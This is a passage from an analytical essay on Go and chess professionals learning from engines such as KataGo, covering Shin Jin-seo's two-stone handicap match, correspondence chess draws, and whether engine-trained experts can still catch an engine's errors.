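The plan failed almost immediately in the first game, on 17 July. KataGo used one of its first moves to approach a corner from three spaces away, which professionals hardly ever do. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him, so he defended too much, and later attacked too much to make up for it. He tried to split White's stones around move 100, fell behind, and then lost five stones in the lower right. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock. Counting his starting lead, he had lost about 47 points.

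Like Praggnanandhaa's rare reply to the Ruy Lopez, KataGo's odd move was slightly inferior but took the opponent out of his preparation. It is unclear whether the handicap mode produced the move. Morse considers the move extremely unlikely without that mode, though KataGo chooses its moves with a little randomness.

Shin's preparation helped him in the second game. When KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, he steered the game into one of the longest standard patterns that engines have introduced. Both sides played 53 moves in about five minutes, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer chances to catch up.

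Morse explains that KataGo went along with this because a player seeing the pattern for the first time would almost certainly make a mistake, and its calculation doesn't allow for an opponent who has memorized the answers, in this case from KataGo itself. Shin didn't have to judge the corner better than KataGo to do this, but he did have to know that it can't take its opponent's memory into account.

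Later in the game he broke his own rule. When a fight began in the centre, he could have connected his stones and waited, which Korea JoongAng Daily describes as the choice with the higher win rate. Instead, he checked that he had enough time and cut White's large group in two. His win rate dipped to 89 percent, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves. This is the best evidence in the match that he used his own judgment. It doesn't prove the engine wrong, since he was winning with either choice and gave up 14 points over the whole game.

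Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his win rate never fell below 95 percent. He took territory and avoided complications. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of his lead on purpose to make the game simpler. Shin lost only seven points over about 110 moves of his own, or 0.06 points a move. Morse doesn't believe the game would have been close without a handicap, even though losses that small suggest it. KataGo would then have needed only half a point to win and would have had no reason to let the game become so simple, and Shin would have had no lead to give up.

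### How much the match can show

Three games are too few to estimate Shin's chance of winning precisely. If his chance in each game had been 10 percent, as FineArt's record against professionals with two stones would suggest, he would have won at least two of the three only about 3 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). His real chance under these conditions was therefore probably higher. But a player with a 40 percent chance per game wins at least two of three 35 percent of the time, and one with a 70 percent chance does so 78 percent of the time, so the result is consistent with either. Shin said he still couldn't claim with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

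Park Jeong-sang, who commentated on the match, went further, telling The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from engines. Morse estimates that a full extra stone is worth about 14 points, while the studies of professional games found a gain of about one point per player, mostly in the opening. Park could still be right if Shin improved much more than the average professional, or if much of the gain comes from knowing how to play against engines in particular. Shin's practice games suggest the second explanation, because he went from no wins to regular wins within a short period of preparation.

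Professionals did worse in other handicap games. KataGo had never lost an unofficial game to a professional who received two stones, according to The Korea Herald's *Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*, and some professionals had lost even with four. Those games were casual and mostly fast, which helps the engine.

The results of an April 2026 event depended heavily on the conditions. In January, *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (Code Name: BlueSpot Operations, 2026) announced a new Go engine and a planned series of handicap matches against top professionals. Startup Recipe reports that the organizers first tested a version called GreenSpot, which ran on a single graphics processor. According to a participant's tally in the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), the professional lost on time with a three-stone handicap and won with four stones. Professionals won one of three games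 with five stones and both games with six.

On those figures, humans need five or six stones, which seems to contradict Shin's result. But the players had five minutes each and then a few 30-second periods, while Shin had five hours. The organizers also didn't name the players, so nobody can tell how strong they were. Seven games can't establish much either, since a win with four stones was followed by two losses with five. The same forum participant wondered whether the developers had trained GreenSpot to make positions complicated for humans. If so, it may be better than KataGo at handicap games without being better at even ones.

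The sponsors of Shin's match plan to repeat it every year. Morse has heard that next time KataGo may think during its opponent's turn and use its handicap mode, still with two stones. That would make a useful comparison, especially if the organizers changed only one setting at a time.

### Humans and engines on the same side

Chess players have also tried working with engines. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer during play. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. Part of Kasparov's advantage had evidently been calculation, which the computers now did for both players.

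From 2005 a chess website ran "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and programs. (Carlsen promotes a different format, with shuffled starting positions, under the same name.) Grandmasters with engines entered the first one, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. They were skilled at choosing which positions to examine and at comparing programs whose results differed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good procedure for using a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly.

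This conclusion rests mainly on one tournament, played when the best programs were only slightly stronger than the best humans and each program had well-known gaps in its knowledge. A human could then improve on an engine's choice fairly often. People have repeated the conclusion many times since, often as if it were permanently true. Correspondence chess can test whether humans still improve on engines' choices, because players have days for each move and the international federation's rules allow engines.

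### World championships without wins

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes how winning margins have shrunk. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. As late as 1996, Edwards had nine more wins than losses in a North American event. He won the world title with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

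No one won a game through play in the next final. The 17 players each met once, for a total of 136 games, and 126 of those were drawn. The other ten counted as wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The ten players credited with those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the world championship. By subtraction, the remaining six missed the title because they had drawn all 16 of their games, including the one against Dronov.

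The federation found only 15 qualified players willing to enter the following final, which began in December 2024, and Tani doubted it could fill the one after that.

The draws show that whatever the best correspondence players still add no longer decides games between them, but they don't prove that the human partner has become useless. Every player in the final had both an engine and human judgment, so if human judgment still helped, it helped both sides. Chess also leaves a lot of room for draws, so a player with slightly better judgment can't win when neither side makes a serious mistake.

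### Fortresses and long plans

One of Edwards's three examples of what a human could add comes from a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. White could castle on move 21 and reach an ending with an extra pawn, in which each side had a queen and one bishop. A well-known opening book recommended this and the engines of the time favoured it, but Edwards says the ending was completely drawn. The bishops moved on squares of opposite colours, so Black could block White's progress on the dark squares, which White's bishop could never attack.

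Chess players call a defence like this a fortress, meaning that one side is ahead in material but has no way through. A fortress is hard for an engine to evaluate because nothing in it ever changes. The engine searches 30 or 40 moves ahead, finds White still a pawn up at the end of every line, and displays an advantage of about a pawn. A human player can reason from the structure. If White must drive the defenders off a particular dark square to make progress, and no White piece can do so, another hundred moves won't help. The player can check this reasoning by trying each possible way in, much as a Go player can check that a surrounded ring has no escape.

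Edwards played a rook move instead of castling. It led to an ending with rooks and, again, bishops on opposite colours, which he judged to be winning although the engines couldn't calculate that far ahead. He won on move 77. His win doesn't prove that castling would only have drawn, and his account of his own games is likely to favour him. Still, he rejected an engine's preferred move for a reason that other players can examine, and few of the Go professionals' reported disagreements with KataGo include such a reason.

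In his second example, from 2017, Edwards surprised the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a bishop move on move 12. In a shallow search, the move appears to lose a piece, and White's win becomes clear only four moves later, with a bishop sacrifice. Edwards, who relied on the engine to check his idea, describes the move as human-inspired and computer-confirmed.

Both games were played before neural-network engines spread through correspondence chess, and Edwards thinks these engines have closed most such gaps. When he checked his old games with them, he found serious errors in almost all the ones he was proud of. He sees the remaining hope for humans in very long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns, where a plan can take more moves than an engine searches.

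He tried this in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to provoke Black into advancing one pawn step by step to a square where it would do harm, and then bring both rooks to the other side of the board. It took him about 40 moves to get the pawn to advance a second time. He believed he could force the next step as well, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

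His plan never got past the second step, so nobody knows whether it would have won. A simpler test would be to enter an engine in a strong correspondence tournament and play its first choice on every move, without human input. If it drew every game, its opponents' human partners would evidently not be adding enough to beat it. If it lost a few, researchers could use the game records to find the positions where people can still improve on its moves.

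## Whether a player trained by an engine can still correct it

Edwards rejected an engine's advice because he could reason about a fortress, which the engines of the time misjudged. A professional who learned most of what she knows from an engine may have no such reason to reject its advice. If she misjudges the same positions as the engine, her agreement is little evidence that it is right, however strong a player she is.

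### What agreement is worth

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. One method is to count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but hearing from a hundred of them gives no more reason to believe a claim than hearing from him alone.

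He proves this with a standard rule of probability. Applied to Go, the rule means that once the engine has recommended a move, a player's agreement multiplies the odds that the move is right by

P(she agrees | the engine is right) / P(she agrees | the engine is wrong)

A player who always agrees with the engine gives no evidence that it is right, because she would also agree if it were wrong. The same is true of a player who agrees 80 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether the engine is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't make a player independent unless she disagrees more often when the engine is wrong than when it is right.

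Goldman describes two ways an expert's agreement with another expert can add some evidence of its own. She may reach her opinion without the other expert's help, like a second eyewitness. Or she may listen to his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after she has answered them. Redecker and his colleagues did roughly the first when they analysed the old Japanese problem in depth themselves. A player who tries her own refutation against an engine's move does something like the second, except that the engine usually evaluates the refutation too. She is independent of the engine only where she can judge the outcome herself, for instance because a group of stones has died.

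The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that experts in the same field very often share some influence. Professional Go players have a known shared influence, since most of them study with KataGo or a closely related engine.

An expert can also test another expert by comparing his answers with her own opinions. A professional who tests KataGo this way will be impressed, but if she got her opinions from KataGo, she is largely comparing KataGo with itself.

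Professionals who trained with the same engine can share its blind spots even if they have never met. *Value of independence between experts* argues that independence is useful because a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a mistake. So a weak player who looks for different faults may add more than another strong player who looks for the same ones. The ring attack on KataGo is an extreme case because, according to *Human games*, even a novice could defend against it.

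### An invented test with 1,000 positions

Suppose an engine recommends a move in each of 1,000 Go positions and is wrong in 20 of them (the numbers are invented). Two players review the moves and object wherever they think the engine is wrong. One player learned Go without engines, and the other learned from this engine.

| | Independent player | Engine-trained player | Someone who never objects |
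|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sound moves wrongly rejected, out of 980 | 98 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct judgments of the engine | 89.2 percent | 96.2 percent | 98.0 percent |
| Share of approved moves that are wrong | 1.1 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Share of objections that are right | 9.3 percent | 9.1 percent | None made |

The engine-trained player judges the engine correctly more often, but she catches only a fifth as many of its errors. The person who never objects gets the highest score, despite catching no errors. When a source is right 98 percent of the time, a score based on how often someone judges it correctly mostly rewards agreeing with it. The quality scores that researchers compute from game records are also biased toward agreement with the engine.

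When the independent player approves a move, the risk that it is wrong falls from 2.0 to 1.1 percent. Approval from the engine-trained player lowers it only to 1.8 percent. Goldman's ratio is 1.8 for the independent player (0.90 / 0.50) and about 1.09 for the engine-trained player (0.98 / 0.90).

The engine-trained player objects less often than the independent player, but about one in 11 of either player's objections identifies a real error. Unless someone checks the objections, both players should defer to the engine, because the independent player would reject 98 sound moves to get rid of ten bad ones. Her objections are useful only as a list of positions to examine, and only if missing an error is worse than making 11 checks.

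The difference grows when several players work together. If five players overlook errors for unrelated reasons, together they will catch about 97 percent of the errors (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19 of the 20. In practice they would catch fewer, because some positions are hard for everybody and some of their oversights would coincide. Five players who learned the same blind spots from the same engine may all catch the same two. The independent players also create more work, because together they will object to about 400 of the sound moves.

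Nobody knows what these rates are for actual professionals. The example assumes that learning from an engine makes a player catch fewer of its errors, but some writers expect the opposite.

### The case that learning builds judgment

*Machine culture*, a 2023 review by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, points out that people can't explore much on their own, so they mostly build on what earlier generations taught them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training and found strategies that human tradition had missed. The review says players then developed moves that differed from both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's. If that is right, players learned from the engine and went beyond it. But the evidence is the jump in novelty that Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured, and part of that could have come from copied corner patterns.

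Karlsson guesses that AlphaGo's success made players re-examine some moves and drop weak rules of thumb, which let them see possibilities they had missed. He compares this to Roger Bannister's four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. He also attributes 60 percent of the improvement to moves that differ from the engine's. That figure seems to come from a misreading, because the study's 40 percent is the share of moves that matched the engine's, not of the improvement. But his guess doesn't depend on the figure. A player who has dropped a false rule can judge better in positions that no engine has shown her.

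Nate Morse described one such lesson to Lantz. Players used to complete a standard corner sequence once they had begun it. They learned from engines that they can stop at almost any point if a move elsewhere is more valuable. A player can apply this in a position she has never analysed, and it could even lead her to suspect that an engine has continued a sequence for too long. Morse thinks top professionals now memorize fewer exact sequences and more of the principles behind engine openings, though he admits he doesn't know their study habits well. Shin Jin-seo's remark that top players have memorized most of the blue spots is evidence against Morse's view.

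There is experimental evidence that people can learn a general principle from a machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points in ten moves through a network of 12 linked nodes. Players saw only the links leading out of their current node. Always taking the most profitable visible link earned at most 2,000 points, but a player who first accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650.

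The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had practised the task. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy. In the groups that began with machines, people learned the strategy from the machines, and it lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 groups.

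Nobody could have memorized the routes, because every network was new to the player. Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in the groups with machines also described the strategy in writing. That is more than the grandmasters managed with AlphaZero's concepts, but "accept losses early" is a much simpler idea. In pilot experiments, people couldn't learn and pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment in which people imitated a machine's better solution, but later learners didn't adopt it. An engine's evaluation of a quiet Go position is probably more like what people failed to pass on in these experiments than like "accept losses early."

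The experiment also couldn't show whether people notice when a machine's lesson is wrong, because the researchers had removed beforehand the networks in which always taking the most profitable link beat a simple rule of taking losses first, about 9 percent of the total. A follow-up could put those networks back and count how many players still took the losses, although the players would need to see more of the network in advance to have any reason to refuse.

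### The case that learning replaces judgment

The competitive player who wrote *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* once met an old acquaintance on a Go server. The man, previously a fairly strong amateur, had reached the highest rank available and was playing like an active professional. He gave an engine all the credit and explained in detail how he had studied with it. The author looked through the man's games and found that he was clearly cheating in every one. The author writes that many cheaters believe they are still choosing their own moves, but they nearly always play the engine's first choice.

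A professional who studies at home and then plays unaided is in a very different situation, and the author accepts that cheaters tend to be lazy to begin with. But the author is also tempted to stop thinking whenever the engine is running. The story is worrying mainly because the acquaintance seems to have believed his own account. If people can't tell whether they are still judging for themselves, professionals' assurances that they understand the engine's moves are weak evidence.

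*Machine culture* argues more generally for the same conclusion. People pass on theories partly because a short rule is easier to learn than a long list of cases. Machines can store and use the cases directly, so people may have less need to develop and teach theories. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest, for example, that biologists who use AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might collect more measured structures to improve the next version and do less to refine their theories of how atoms interact. They add that theories may stay important for human understanding.

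The old Go rule against invading a corner early came with a theory explaining it. The theory was at least partly wrong, but a student could argue from it and apply it to a new position. A player who replaces it with several hundred memorized engine evaluations will play better but have less to argue from.

Karlsson suggests that open engines may have helped players by letting them bypass reasoning. On this account, players absorbed huge numbers of engine moves, and their old explanations had only held them back. He presents this as good news, and for playing strength it may be. But a player who improved this way has few reasons of her own for disagreeing with the engine. Her instinct might still warn her that a move is wrong, but if she trained that instinct on engine moves, it will be least useful in positions that engines consistently misjudge.

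Learners' choice of teachers could make the problem worse. In the network experiment, 90 percent of the players who could learn directly from a machine chose to do so. By the last generation, everyone in those groups had learned from a line of teachers that began with a machine, and every line that began with a first-generation human had ended. The players' choice was sensible because the machines had better scores. But in the example with 1,000 positions, pupils who choose their teacher by the share of correct judgments will pick the engine-trained player, and none will learn from the player who catches five times as many errors.

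One reason the strongest professionals adopted the new corner patterns most, according to Choi and colleagues, is that no human is good enough to teach them, so an engine is more useful to them than to anyone else. If so, the people best qualified to correct an engine are also the ones who learn most from it.

This case's weak point is its assumption that professionals had a useful ability to lose. By KataGo's scoring, professional openings hadn't improved for 66 years, so many of the old reasons for objecting to a move were probably bad. If a professional from 2010 would have caught only two of the 20 errors and rejected 200 sound moves, her successors lost no useful ability by training with engines.

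### The case that the order of training decides

Some experienced players think the effect depends on how a player uses the engine and what she knows beforehand. The reader who replied to Karlsson finds it very helpful to check alternative sequences with an engine, "so long as you are independently strong enough" to judge most of the answers. Morse has the same concern about weaker players, who he says are now far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees. When he was learning, he would decide after a game that another move had probably been better, then try it the next time without knowing whether he was right.

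A player can notice a mistake in the engine's verdict only by comparing it with her own opinion, and she may never form one if she looks at the engine's choice first.

Morse once thought he had caught KataGo in an error in a game it played against itself. One side had apparently overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. Data kept by the person who ran the game showed that the engine had found the tactic and played into that line anyway, as the most complicated alternative to losing by a point. Morse's objection was wrong, as most objections to a strong engine will be, but he could raise it only because he had worked out the position himself.

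The chess training experiment supports the idea that players should think before they see the answer, and the Go teacher Ryu and the amateur Hu hold much the same view. But the experiment measured how well players played afterwards, not whether they could catch an engine's errors. Kim Chae-young's experience is evidence against the idea, since she gave up an intuition she had formed before engines. Judgment that a player forms early can survive only if she keeps trusting it when the engine disagrees, and a sensible player will often decide to trust the engine instead.

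The view that a properly trained player can catch an engine's errors is hard to refute as people usually state it, because any player who misses an error can be said to have trained badly. A fair test would specify the training in advance. Researchers could randomly assign pupils at several Go schools either to write down their own move before seeing the engine's or to see the engine's move straight away. After a year, all the pupils would see engine recommendations in endgames with exact solutions, in fights over surrounded groups and in classic problems. The recommendations would be provably wrong in some positions and right in others that look similar. Researchers would count both the errors pupils caught and the correct moves they rejected, to distinguish good judgment from stubbornness.

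A second comparison could be between professionals who reached a high level before 2017 and younger ones with the same rating. The younger players should catch at least as many of an engine's errors if learning from it builds judgment, but fewer, however they trained, if it replaces judgment. Differences in age and experience would make this result less certain than the result from the schools. None of the large studies of Go or chess professionals has counted objections of this kind.

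### What other fields would need

Brinkmann and colleagues call games a rare case where strategies discovered by machines have changed how people solve problems. Go and chess have several features that made this easier, and few occupations have all of them.

Because the rules of Go and chess don't change, a position that was bad for White in 1950 is still bad for White, so what an engine learned in training remains valid, and so does what a player learned from it. In fields where conditions change, an engine can start making more mistakes while its past record still looks excellent. If the two players in the example kept objecting at the same rates, the independent one would become the better judge even by overall accuracy once the engine was wrong in more than about one position in six.

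The result of a game is also beyond dispute. Goldman thinks a source's record may be the best evidence a layperson has, provided she can eventually check it. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which only an expert can assess today but anyone there can check on the day. Predictions that a group of stones will die or that a player will win can be checked in the same way. A claim that one opening move is half a point better than another never becomes so easy to check. Even in Go, then, the record shows that an engine is very good overall without confirming each of its verdicts. In a field where people still disagree about the outcome after the fact, a layperson wouldn't have even this evidence of overall skill.

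A Go player can easily test an objection by playing out her move at home, then taking it back and trying again. The test isn't perfect, because she may lose through a later mistake, or the engine may also misjudge the final position. Eleven checks for each real error is reasonable if a check takes five minutes, but far too many if each one means treating a patient differently or building a second bridge. Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory, but this takes much more work. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that AlphaFold's discoveries haven't yet led people to new intuitions, as those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero did. Its errors will therefore come to light mostly through measurements rather than through the judgment of people who have learned from it.

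Players can also consult rival engines, but shared weaknesses limit how much this helps. According to Jane Street's post on KataGo, superhuman engines in general were known to be weak in large fights across the board and in certain unusual shapes, even in ordinary games. Other fields may have even fewer systems to compare. *Machine culture* warns that market forces could leave the world with a few dominant AI models, which could reduce cultural diversity.

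Whether a machine can confirm human judgment also depends on what it learned from. AlphaGo Zero could confirm old human openings because it was trained without human games. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so one that agrees with the experts may be repeating them. The experts may also be repeating the model if they have read its answers.

Finally, professional players must regularly compete without help, which gives them a reason to learn to judge positions themselves and exposes those who can't. The acquaintance on the Go server could hide his dependence only because he played online. Most people who use a program at work are never asked to do that work without it, so neither they nor their employers would notice if they had lost the ability.

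For people to improve by learning from a machine, as Go professionals did, their field needs fairly stable rules and results clear enough to show that the machine's way is better. The machine's methods must be simple enough to learn. To correct the machine, people need a practical way to test their objections and a source of objections other than the machine, such as unaided practice, measurements, or a rival program that learned in a different way. A rival program is useful but not essential if people have another source. Some regular unaided work is essential wherever the correction is supposed to come from human judgment, because otherwise nobody can tell whether that judgment still exists. A field where results are clear but tests are hard to run could therefore see the same improvement and convergence as Go, while the machine's remaining errors went unnoticed for years.
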